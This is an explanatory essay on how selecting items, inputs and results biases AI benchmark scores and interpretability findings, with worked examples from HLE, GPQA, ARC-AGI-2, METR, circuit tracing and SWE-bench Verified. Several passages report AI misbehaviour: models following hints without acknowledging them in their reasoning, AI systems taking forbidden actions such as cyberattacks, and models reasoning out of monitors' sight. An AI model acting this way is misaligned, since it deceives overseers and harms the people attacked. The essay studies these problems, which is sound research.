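Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 academic questions on subjects from mathematics to classical ballet. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected them from nearly 1,000 experts and offered $500,000 in prizes. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers' software tested each submitted question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, all leading models at the time. It also tested questions without images on o1-mini and o1-preview.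 A question with a short written answer could go forward only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question could go forward even if one model got it right, to allow for lucky guesses.

Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 (19%) produced questions that stumped the models. Human reviewers cut these to 6,000 candidates and then to the 2,500 public questions and a private set, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the version published in *Nature*. The share of distinct questions that passed the model filter is unknown, because contributors could revise a question and try again. The organisers encouraged revisions, such as adding more answer options, when a model reached the right answer by bad reasoning.

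The two papers give these scores:

| Model | Took part in the filtering? | Score on HLE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | No | 8.5% (text questions only) |
| o3-mini | No | 13.4% (text questions only) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No, released later | 21.6% |
| GPT-5 | No, released later | 25.3% |

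Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design". The models used to filter questions score above zero only because their answers vary from run to run, so they sometimes solve a question they had failed before. Phan and colleagues chose to keep those questions, and they warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

The filter makes some comparisons unfair. On the text questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored 8.5% and o1 scored 7.8%, but the organisers had removed nearly every question that o1 got right and had not done the same for R1. The result is therefore not evidence that R1 was the better model. Grok 2 was also not used in the filtering but scored 3.0%, perhaps because it was weaker than o1 or because it tended to answer the same questions correctly as the models that were used.

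The filter also exaggerates progress. Suppose an old model can solve 800 of 1,000 candidate questions, and the builders keep the 200 it always fails. A new model solves the same 800 and 80 of the rest. The score rises from 0% to 40% on the exam, but only from 80% to 88% on all the candidates. These invented numbers are plausible, since at least one of the filtering models was right on roughly four-fifths of the attempts at HLE. By early 2026 Gemini 3 Pro had reached 40.4% on the text questions. That is real progress on questions the models of 2024 got wrong, but it doesn't mean that AI went from knowing 8% of what experts know to knowing 40%.

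Phan and colleagues describe the low scores as a significant gap between models and human experts. Much of that gap came from how the exam was made. Every question came from a person who believed they knew the answer, and it entered the exam only after models had failed to give that answer.

### How the filter collects wrong answer keys

If a question's answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. Faulty questions therefore pass this kind of filter almost automatically, while sound ones pass only if they are hard. If 5% of the 70,000 attempted submissions to HLE had a wrong key, that would be 3,500 questions. If all of them passed, they would make up 27% of the 13,000 that went to human reviewers.

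The reviewers had graduate degrees, but the organisers did not expect them to check a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes. After the release, the organisers paid the public to report errors and recruited students to work through a sample of questions. Several groups have since estimated how many faulty questions remain.

FutureHouse, a research organisation, checked the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam against published literature and found that about 29% had wrong or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's organisers ran their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question. They argue that several reviewers are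 needed because one may know of a decades-old paper that the others have missed. They also say that some answers come from contributors' own experiments and are hard to find in print. They estimate a disagreement rate of 15.4% across all subjects, after auditing 200 questions, removing or revising others with similar faults, and auditing another 200.

In the largest audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Alibaba accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many revisions changed only the written explanation, which doesn't affect the score, so 1,143 is not the number of wrong answers. The published results imply that the researchers changed the question or the answer in about 26% of the text items.

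Those changes raised the scores of all the models they tested:

| Model | All text questions, before | All text questions, after | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
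| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

So wrong answer keys had lowered scores by roughly 8 to 12 points. The models' ranking did not change, but the gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 shrank from seven points to five.

The same figures offer some evidence that the filter let in faulty questions whether or not they were hard. The table implies that GPT-5.2 scored about 40% on the questions that Zhai and colleagues left alone and 52.5% on the changed ones after correction, while Grok 4.1 scored about 24% and 43%. The corrected questions were easier, as one would expect if sound questions had to be hard to pass the filter and faulty ones did not. Scores on the corrected questions may also be higher because Zhai and colleagues used models' answers to help find suspicious questions and suggest repairs, which could have biased the corrections towards answers that models give. Experts made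 the final decisions, which limits this problem but may not remove it.

### SimpleQA

OpenAI's SimpleQA used a much weaker filter than HLE. It has 4,326 short factual questions, such as who received a particular engineering award in 2010. Question writers saw answers from four OpenAI models and could continue with a question only if at least one answer was wrong (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). All four models were versions of GPT-4 until late in the project, when the researchers replaced one with the older GPT-3.5 to let in slightly easier questions. They do not report how many questions the writers abandoned.

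SimpleQA's rule requires at least one model to fail a question, which is much easier to satisfy than a rule like HLE's, which requires every model to fail. Suppose four models each have a probability θ of answering a question correctly, independently of one another. The question passes SimpleQA's rule with probability 1 − θ⁴ and a rule like HLE's with probability (1 − θ)⁴. If θ is 0.5, those probabilities are 94% and 6%. Real models tend to fail on the same questions, which narrows the gap, but SimpleQA's rule still removes mainly the questions that all four models usually answer correctly. GPT-4o scored 38.2% on the finished SimpleQA test, compared with 2.7% on HLE.

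Wei and colleagues worried that their test was hard only for their own models, so they also ran Anthropic's. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right, and they concluded that the questions were probably hard for leading models in general. That conclusion is reasonable, but it does not make the comparison between the companies fair. The rule required a wrong answer, and declining to answer did not count as one. It therefore favoured questions that GPT-4 models answered wrongly over questions they declined. On the finished test, GPT-4o answered 60.8% of questions wrongly and declined 1%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 36.1% wrongly and declined 35%. Much of that difference is surely real, since GPT-4o hardly ever declined, but the filter raises GPT-4o's error rate in particular. A newer OpenAI model, o1-preview, had the highest score, 42.7%.

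SimpleQA has far fewer wrong keys than HLE because it had a second filter that worked in the opposite direction. A second person answered each question without seeing the first answer, and the researchers dropped the question if the two disagreed. When a third person answered a random 1,000 of the remaining questions, about 3% turned out to be faulty. The automatic grader counted 94.4% of the third person's answers as matching the key. That figure overstates how well people answer short factual questions in general, because the test contains only questions on which two people had already agreed, and because the people could look things up.

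### BIG-Bench Hard

Builders can filter whole tasks instead of single questions. BIG-Bench is a collection of 204 language tasks. By 2022 the best models had beaten the average human rater on 65% of them, according to *A Survey on In-context Learning* (2023). Suzgun and colleagues then built BIG-Bench Hard from 23 of the remaining tasks. According to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023), they excluded every task on which the best reported model beat the average rater. They also excluded tasks with no human score, fewer than 103 examples, more than three subtasks, or answers that a program could not easily mark.

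This rule guarantees that the best of the earlier models trails people on all 23 tasks, so it lowers those models' scores relative to the human average. It also favors tasks where the models were unlucky or the raters were lucky. If a model and the raters were equally good at a task, the task would still qualify whenever the raters happened to do slightly better.

Models soon did better on these tasks. The earlier results came from asking models for an answer directly. When Suzgun and colleagues asked models to reason step by step first, OpenAI's Codex beat the average rater on 17 of the 23 tasks. Some of that might have been regression to the mean, since they had chosen tasks on which models had done badly. But they also ran Codex with the direct prompt, and it beat the average rater on only five. The difference is a fair measure of what the new prompt added on these tasks. It probably overstates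 what the prompt would add across all 204 tasks, since models could already do many of them with the direct prompt.

*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025), which introduced a replacement, gives some reasons why the original set became too easy for models. The original set's builders had targeted the weaknesses of models at the time, so most problems need only a few steps of reasoning. Some problems could also be solved by shortcuts. In a task about naming shapes from drawing commands, the answer was "triangle" whenever the commands included exactly three lines. A filter that keeps the problems models fail can't detect such a shortcut until some model starts to use it.

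### GPQA Diamond and the expert score

When builders keep items that people solved, they raise the human score that models have to beat. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, is one example. Rein and colleagues (2023) had each question answered by two other experts in the field and by three skilled people from different fields who could search the web. On the full collection of 546 questions, the experts were right about 65% of the time and the others about 34%.

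The Diamond subset, which developers quote most often, consists of the 198 questions that the experts got right and most of the non-experts got wrong, with some allowance for an expert who made a mistake and then recognised it. The same people's answers to these questions give the experts a score of about 81% and the non-experts about 22%, while random guessing would give 25%. The non-experts, who were skilled and had web access, did worse than chance only because the selection rule had removed most of the questions they got right.

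In 2024 OpenAI had a new group of experts with doctorates answer the Diamond questions, and they scored about 70%. They were different people working under different conditions, but we would expect a drop from the original 81% without the luck in the first group's answers. A model that scores 75% on Diamond therefore beats the new experts but not the original ones, and the new experts' score is the better comparison. Even 70% is probably too high an estimate of how experts would do on graduate-level science questions in general, since Diamond leaves out the ones that specialists tend to get wrong.

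The net effect on the models' scores is less certain, because dropping the questions that experts got wrong raises the scores, while dropping those that non-experts could answer with a search engine lowers them.

### ARC-AGI-2 and the perfect panel

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, tried the puzzles on more than 400 members of the public. It kept a puzzle for evaluation only if at least two people had solved it within two attempts. The foundation reports a human score of 100% for the panel as a whole and about 60% for the average participant.

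The rule guarantees the 100%, because it excludes any puzzle that the panel failed. The figure is sound evidence that some people can solve each puzzle without special training, but it is not the rate at which any person solves the puzzles. The rule can also admit puzzles that most people fail. If ten people try a puzzle and each has a 20% chance of solving it, at least two will succeed 62% of the time.

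A model that scores 70% would be 30 points behind the panel and 10 points ahead of the average participant. The panel pools the best results of many people, so it is the wrong comparison for a single run of a model. A fairer comparison for the panel would be many different models, with a puzzle counted as solved if any two of them solve it. The average participant is a better comparison for a single run, though 60% is somewhat too high for the puzzles as first written, because the foundation removed those that nobody or only one person could solve.

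### Human times from people who finished

METR, a research group that tests AI agents, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times from successful human attempts only. For some tasks that nobody had completed, the researchers estimated a time.

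Suppose five engineers attempt a task. Two finish, in one hour and four hours, and three give up after eight hours each. The geometric mean of the successful times is two hours, so the task is recorded as taking two hours. But the five engineers worked 29 hours in total to produce two solutions, or 14.5 hours per solution.

Leaving out people's failed attempts usually makes a task look shorter, especially a hard task on which many people give up. This leads to an underestimate of a model's time horizon, because its successes on such tasks count as successes on shorter ones. The bias can go the other way if people fail by rushing, since those who remain are slower and more careful.

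The rule also affects how to read the 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that take successful people two hours. That doesn't necessarily make it less reliable than people, since only two of the five engineers in the example succeeded. To compare reliability, METR or its readers would have to count people's failures the same way they count the model's.

### Smaller tests that keep the ranking

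Some builders filter an existing benchmark to make it cheaper to run or better at separating models. In *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets*, Gupta, Ross and colleagues (2024) ran seven leading open models on three multiple-choice tests. They removed a random 90% of the questions that all seven answered correctly with high confidence, keeping the rest so that later models would still face some easy questions. They also removed near-duplicates and questions that all seven could answer from the options alone.

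The filter cut ARC, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI-2, from 3,530 questions to 1,097. The ranking of 11 models hardly changed, though the bottom two swapped places. On all three tests, the filtered rankings agreed more closely with users' votes on Chatbot Arena. But every score fell. On ARC, the top model, Qwen2-72B, dropped from 93.9% to 83.0%, and its lead over DBRX, another of the seven, grew from 3.4 points to 9.8.

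Questions that every model gets right add the same number of points to each score, so removing them lowers all the scores and widens the gaps between them. Since 31% of the questions remained, differences between the seven models should grow by a factor of about 3.2 (1/0.31), and the difference above grew by 2.9. A reader who knows the filtering rule can also estimate a model's score on the full test. If Qwen2-72B had solved all the removed questions, its full score would be 0.31 × 83.0% + 0.69 × 100%, or 94.7%, which is less than a point above its actual score. Readers can't make this estimate for a filter like HLE's, because nobody has published how each model did on the rejected questions.

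Rankings are most reliable when the filter affects all the models equally. Phang and colleagues found that models fell several places in the rankings when a test had been filtered against them. Gupta and colleagues reduced this risk by dropping a question only when seven models from different developers agreed.

Tests of AI agents are expensive enough that developers have a strong reason to use only part of a benchmark. Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, compared ways of choosing the part, using published results from ten benchmarks. One method chooses the tasks that closest to half of the other agents have solved. It adapts an idea from Ndzomga, who wanted to predict rankings, for which a task that every agent solves or fails is of little use. Asgari and colleagues measured how far the success rate on a fifth of the tasks was from the rate on all of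 them:

| Way of choosing a fifth of the tasks | Typical error on SWE-bench Verified | Typical error on SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 3.3 points | 3.0 points |
| Tasks that about half of other agents solve | 12.6 points | 20.4 points |
| Tasks that a language model rates hardest on several factors | 25.8 points | 17.2 points |
| Some from each category, such as software project and length | 1.8 points | 3.6 points |

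Choosing tasks of medium difficulty pulls scores towards 50%, so the direction of the error depends on how hard the benchmark is. On SWE-bench Verified, where most agents do well, the typical agent solved about 60% of the chosen tasks, compared with 73% of a random sample. On the harder SWE-Bench Pro, the same method raised the typical success rate from about 27% to 48%. On GAIA, where agents solve about half the tasks, the method was slightly more accurate than random choice.

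Choosing the tasks that look hardest lowers the score but helps find failures. With the best such method, 53% of the chosen tasks on SWE-bench Verified exposed a failure, about twice the rate in a random sample. Developers should use this method to find bugs, but they should not report the resulting score as the agent's success rate.

Sampling from each category uses no earlier results, and it had the lowest typical error on five of the ten benchmarks. It cut the cost of running GPT-5.2 Codex on SWE-bench Verified from $225 to $47 and came within 0.8 points of the full score. On a set of competitive programming problems, however, its typical error was 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for random choice. A random sample has larger errors on some benchmarks, but they fall on both sides of the true score.

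## Elicitation and interpretability results on inputs that already responded

Benchmark builders choose items to measure a model. Researchers who want to know how a model does something also have to be selective, because they need inputs on which the model does it. Elicitation researchers look for prompts, tools or settings that bring out an ability, and interpretability researchers look inside the model for the computation behind it. Both often try a technique on many inputs and report on the ones where it worked.

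### Facts the model already knows

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) investigates where GPT-2 XL, an early language model, stores factual knowledge. The researchers took statements the model could complete correctly and added random noise to its representation of the subject's name. Then they restored parts of the model's internal activity to see which ones brought the right answer back. This only works on facts the model gets right, since otherwise there is no correct answer to lose, so they drew 1,000 facts at random from those for which the model named the correct answer before any other capitalised word. A randomised withdrawal trial starts with patients who responded to the treatment for the same reason.

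The results support a claim about how GPT-2 XL recalls facts it can recall, but do not show what happens inside the model when it guesses or gets a fact wrong. "Known" is also a loose term here, because the model gave the correct continuation an average probability of only 27%. If it had chosen words in proportion to their probabilities, it would usually have said something else.

Researchers who edit facts, by changing a model's parameters so that it gives a different answer, use a similar filter. *SUIT* (2025) tested an editing method on the CounterFact dataset, keeping only the facts that the model answered correctly beforehand, to avoid confusing replacing a fact with adding one. The researchers could not use this filter on a second dataset, ZsRE, because the model rarely gave the answer in the key, so they checked whether editing preserved the model's earlier answers, right or wrong.

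The CounterFact score is therefore evidence about overwriting known facts. A company that wants to teach a model about events after its training needs to add new facts, and the score could overstate or understate how well that would work. New facts might be harder to add, or easier because no old answer competes with them.

The filter matters more for truth probes, which are small classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict whether a statement is true. Suppose a probe is right on 95% of statements about facts the model knows and 50% of the rest. If 40% of the statements in actual use are about facts the model doesn't know, the probe's accuracy is 77%. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a third category, "neither", using artificial statements to stand in for facts the model lacks. The researchers caution that these statements still need to be checked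 to see whether they capture how models represent the unknown.

Testing only on known facts also makes it hard to tell what a probe detects. If the model always has the right answer, a probe for truth and a probe for what the model would say give identical results. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a similar problem. A probe fitted only on cases where the model followed its instructions could not distinguish the true answer from the prescribed one, and more test cases of the same kind did not reveal this. A probe fitted on a mixture of cases, including some where the two answers differed, identified the truth perfectly in the final layer of the main model tested. The mixed training set was also larger, which may explain part of the improvement.

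People who use a probe in practice cannot repeat the knowledge filter, because it requires an answer key. The model's internal signal of whether it can answer is a poor substitute. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports some evidence that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku invented an answer because it recognised a researcher's name, which wrongly triggered the signal that it could name one of their papers.

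### Answers that a hint changed

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and safety researchers want to know whether that text mentions what determined the answer. In a 2025 study, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

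Restricting the count in this way is right for the question Chen and colleagues asked, because a model that ignored a hint has no influence to acknowledge and shouldn't be faulted for not mentioning it. But the 25% is therefore a share of only the answers that a hint influenced, not the share of all answers that Claude explained honestly.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions, and published enough figures to work out other rates. Each model answered each question once without a hint and once with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. Five of the hints were text, which gives 29,880 runs. In 10,276 of them (34%) the model switched to the hinted answer, and in 7,161 of those (70%) its reasoning acknowledged the hint. The last column below is a calculation from the published counts:

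| Hint | Runs where the model switched, out of 5,976 | Hint acknowledged, among switches | Switched without acknowledging, among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 (11%) | 35.5% | 7% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 (34%) | 53.9% | 16% |
| A tag beside the question contains this answer | 1,531 (26%) | 69.9% | 8% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 (47%) | 77.7% | 11% |
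| A leaked answer key gives this answer | 3,232 (54%) | 79.4% | 11% |

The first hint has the lowest acknowledgement rate, but it produced the fewest unacknowledged switches because it seldom changed an answer. It produced fewer than even the leaked key, which has the highest acknowledgement rate.

Comparisons between models change in the same way. ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of its switches and Qwen3.5-27B in 68.3%, but Qwen switched about twice as often. I roughly calculate that each model followed a hint without acknowledging it in about 14% of runs. Qwen's reasoning is more informative once a hint has changed its answer, but someone who wants to know how often hints change answers without acknowledgment has no reason to prefer Qwen.

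The hint may not have caused every switch. The sixth hint had no text and only moved the wrong answer to the top of the list, yet models switched to that answer in 186 runs. If 186 of the switches under the "earlier conversation" hint would have happened anyway, the acknowledgement rate for the other 464 would be about 50%, not 35.5%. Running each question twice without a hint would show how often answers change by themselves.

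The rate also depends on the wording of the hints and on how the reasoning is judged. Young found 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly double the earlier figure, and suggests that more explicit hints, a looser standard for what counts as acknowledgement, and updates to the model could explain the gap. The overall rate was 70% under one grading method and 83% under another.

Hints that point to wrong answers may also be unusual. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2% of the time. In ordinary use, nobody has a second run without the hint, so a person reading the reasoning can't tell which answers belong to the group that the 70% describes. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) left out artificial hints, looked for contradictions in models' reasoning on standard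 benchmarks, and still found unfaithful reasoning. The problem therefore exists outside the hint experiments, but those experiments cannot show how common it is there.

### The prompts that researchers show

Lindsey and colleagues used a method called circuit tracing. They trained a substitute for part of the model, built from "features" that often correspond to recognisable ideas, and traced which features contributed to a given word. When Claude 3.5 Haiku named Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas, the trace included features for Texas. The substitute may work differently from the real model, so the researchers also replaced the Texas features with California ones in the real model, which then answered Sacramento instead.

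"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that its method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and that the published examples come from those successes. The paper calls the examples existence proofs and "undoubtedly a biased sample". Selecting successes is a sound way to show that a mechanism exists. The researchers tried to run their validation experiments only after choosing the examples, which gives some protection against the double dipping that Kriegeskorte and colleagues found in neuroscience, where the same data were used for both selection and analysis.

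The examples do not show how often the model works this way. In one of them, the model chose "rabbit" as a rhyme before it began the line of verse. The researchers found such planned words in about half the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the method may have missed the plan. If every plan they found was real, the model planned in at least about half of those poems, but the share could be different for poems in general. The researchers reported gaining insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that share may not hold for other prompts either, because they chose the prompts and judged for themselves what counted as insight.

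Readers could also conclude that the model is simpler than it is. If the method works best on simple computations, the published examples will be simpler than typical ones. Lindsey and colleagues say their most consistent finding was how complex the model's computations are, even on fairly simple prompts.

The method's overall accuracy figure also comes from selected cases. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) report in *Circuit Tracing* that their best substitute for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next word, or piece of a word, as the original in 50% of cases. They counted only cases that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, to avoid "boring" ones. Excluding the original's mistakes probably raised the figure, while excluding its confident answers probably lowered it, so the rate on ordinary text could be higher or lower than 50%.

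### Settings tuned on the test inputs

Researchers can keep every input and still select results by trying many settings and reporting the best one. This is common in activation steering, where researchers add a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity while it runs. They must choose which of the model's layers to add it to, and how strongly.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Anthropic researchers used steering to test whether models can report on their own internal states. They extracted a pattern for each of 50 words, injected it and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 both noticed the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and injection strength. The researchers describe the paper's opening examples as "intentionally cherry-picked", but they chose the 50 words at random.

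Choosing the best setting can inflate such a figure even when the words are chosen at random. Suppose ten settings each have a true success rate of 10%, and a researcher tests each on 50 words. If the results are independent, the best setting will average about 17% in the test but 10% on new words.

Luck probably explains little of the 20% success rate. A reworded prompt gave 18% in 50 trials, and the chosen setting also produced some successes in every category of a separate set of words. The models also did not often claim to notice thoughts that were not there. Anthropic's released models made no false reports in 100 trials without an injection.

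That comparison leaves open whether injection simply makes a model more likely to say yes. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) raises this objection to yes-or-no questions about injected thoughts. Anthropic's researchers had tested for this by injecting the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally answered no, and the number of yeses did not rise. The result was less reassuring when they asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment. Injection then raised the rate of yeses from 20% to 42%, but only 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection. A general tendency to say yes could account for much of that rise, though it cannot explain how the model named the right concept in the main experiment.

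The 20% therefore supports the claim that Opus 4.1 can sometimes detect and name an injected concept, but not that the model's reports about itself are right a fifth of the time. The best setting did not carry over to all of the researchers' experiments. When they tested whether the model could tell its own words from words they had inserted into its response, the previously successful layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, had no useful effect, and a layer just over halfway through worked best. They could identify the right layer only by trying several and comparing the results.

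### Why safety testers should look for favourable inputs

A safety evaluator has good reason to select deliberately in all these ways. If the question is whether a model can carry out a cyberattack at all, one genuine success is enough to show that it can. Most prompts are a poor test of this, because a failure may only mean that the prompt was bad.

Attackers will also select prompts. They will try many, keep the ones that work and share them. If an attack has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding on each independent attempt, the model would look harmless in an average over typical prompts, but someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success.

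Looking for favourable inputs also makes a failure more informative, much as a drug that fails in people who reliably take it is unlikely to help people who don't. If skilled evaluators cannot get a model to do something with the best prompts, tools and extra training they can devise, it is less likely to do it for anyone else, though how much less depends on how good their search was. Lindsey and colleagues say that if their method found no problem in a model, that would be only modest evidence that the model is safe, because the method could easily have missed one.

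The defence holds only if the success is real, and a long search produces false successes. If an automatic grader wrongly passes 1% of failures, 500 failed attempts will produce about five false successes. Evaluators should therefore check each success by hand or with a stricter test before announcing that a model has a dangerous ability.

### When people read the result as a rate

Suppose evaluators try 200 prompts once each, and ten of them get a model to write a program that exploits a software flaw. They run those ten prompts five more times each and get 40 working programs out of 50. The model succeeds 80% of the time on those ten prompts, but a new prompt of the same kind has about a 5% chance of working.

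Which figure matters depends on whether an attacker can recognise a success. Anyone can run the 200 programs and see which ones work, so an attacker can discard the 190 failures with little effort, and after that the 80% applies. Plans that take months to carry out are harder to test. If the attacker cannot tell the ten good plans from the 190 bad ones, 5% is the better guide to the danger. The FDA similarly asks drug companies whether doctors could identify the patients for whom the drug works.

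Testing on prompts chosen for their past responses can also make a safety fix look better than it is. Suppose a developer collects prompts that drew a harmful answer from a model, retrains the model to refuse, and runs the same prompts again. With the Beta distribution used earlier, regression to the mean alone would make a useless fix seem to halve the harmful answers. The developer should therefore compare the result with a rerun of the old model on the same prompts.

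### Inputs that researchers cannot choose

In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey explained why Anthropic's team had moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding how neural networks work. Over the previous year, the team had shifted towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that AI systems, including Claude, have taken harmful or forbidden actions, such as cyberattacks on real people and systems, and investigators need to know what the model was "thinking". Another is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitoring their internal activity directly matters more. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which included a plan to measure progress with empirical feedback.

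Both kinds of safety work make a method's failures harder to leave out. Someone investigating an incident has to explain that incident and cannot switch to a prompt that is easier to trace. At circuit tracing's 2025 success rate, about three in four incidents would lack a satisfying explanation. The true share could be larger if researchers tended to pick prompts they expected to understand, or smaller because methods have improved.

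One newer method produces an explanation for any internal state it is given. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues trained one model to describe another's internal states in words, and a third to reconstruct those states from the descriptions. A better reconstruction suggests that the description contains more of the original information, but the description can still be false. The researchers present case studies from their safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and support them with other methods.

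They also report that, on broader measurements, the descriptions became more informative as training went on. On a benchmark where AI agents had to work out what was wrong with a misaligned model, agents with the new tool did better than those without it. This is stronger evidence of usefulness than case studies alone, because the benchmark also counts investigations that fail. But that model was deliberately misaligned, and agents may have a different success rate on faults that arise by accident in training, which may be harder to find.

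## Items re-checked, removed or left unreported after the results

Evaluators often re-check a test after seeing the results. For example, when a strong model fails a question that looks easy, they may investigate and find that the answer key is wrong. Correcting the key improves the test. But if they investigate only the failures, their corrections can only raise the score, and any wrong answers that the grader accepted still count as correct. Checking the scoring of only the items a system failed, or only those it passed, is called a *one-sided re-check*. Specialists in laboratory medicine argued about a similar practice in the 1990s.

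### Discrepant analysis

Researchers usually evaluate a new test for an infection by running it and an established test on the same samples. The established test is sometimes wrong too, so when the two disagree, either could be wrong. In discrepant analysis, researchers settle the disagreements with a third test. Where the first two tests agree, they assume both are right.

Alula Hadgu, a statistician at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, criticised the method in *The Lancet* in 1996, when laboratories were using it to evaluate DNA tests for chlamydia. Hadgu objected that the new test's results partly determine which samples get a third test, and therefore the standard by which researchers judge the new test. The third test can turn a disagreement into a success for the new test, but samples on which the first two tests agree are not retested. The new test's measured sensitivity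 (the share of infected samples it detects) and specificity (the share of uninfected samples it calls negative) can therefore rise but not fall.

Defenders replied that relying on culture alone would be worse. Culture, the established method, means growing the organism in a laboratory, and it missed many infections. When a DNA test found those infections, researchers would wrongly count them as false positives.

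A small example shows that both sides were partly right. Suppose 100 of 1,000 samples are infected. Culture detects 80% of the infections and never gives a false positive. The new DNA test detects 90% of the infections but gives false positives on 45 of the 900 uninfected samples (5%). If the two tests miss infections independently, they disagree on 71 samples: 8 infections that only culture detects, 18 that only the DNA test detects, and the 45 false positives.

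| How researchers decide which samples are infected | Sensitivity of DNA test | Specificity of DNA test |
|---|---|---|
| They know the truth | 90% | 95% |
| Culture alone | 90% | 93.2% |
| A perfect third test settles disagreements | 91.8% | 95.0% |
| A third test that repeats 30 of the 45 false positives settles disagreements | 93.8% | 98.3% |

With a perfect third test, discrepant analysis corrects the unfairly low specificity and adds less than two points to the sensitivity. That bias remains because nobody retests the two infections that both tests missed. The bias grows when the third test tends to make the same mistakes as the new one, as another DNA test might if the samples were contaminated. Two-thirds of the false positives then look like infections that culture missed, and the DNA test's error rate on uninfected samples appears to be 1.7% instead of 5%.

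Researchers can investigate disagreements without this bias if they keep the results out of the score. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel*, which covers a test for infections in joint fluid, reports extra tests on the disputed samples but calculates the panel's accuracy from the original comparison. Even then, the investigation can find only errors that led to a disagreement. In *Automated Scoring of Chromogenic Media for Detection of Methicillin-Resistant Staphylococcus aureus*, which evaluated software that reads culture plates, a supervisor or laboratory director reviewed the image when the software and a technologist disagreed, and sometimes found that the technologist had missed a colony of bacteria. This kind of review can't show how often both missed one.

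### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

AI evaluators face the same problem when an automatic grader and a model disagree. SWE-bench Verified consists of the 500 coding tasks that passed OpenAI's review in 2024. By early 2026, progress on it had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were caused by problems with the models or with the tasks.

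OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team verified any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need, such as the function name `get_annotation`, which one task's description never mentioned. In another 26, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For example, one description covered a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests also covered two others.

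The 59.4% fault rate applies to tasks that one model had trouble with, not to the whole benchmark. Faulty tasks collect among a model's failures for the same reason that wrong answer keys collected in Humanity's Last Exam. But even if every task outside the audit was sound, the 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the 500, well above the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain had estimated.

The auditors also found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI judged almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a remark that such a parameter had probably been added around version 4.1 of Django, the software in question. The model had apparently learned about the change in training, so its pass was poor evidence that it could have worked out the fix.

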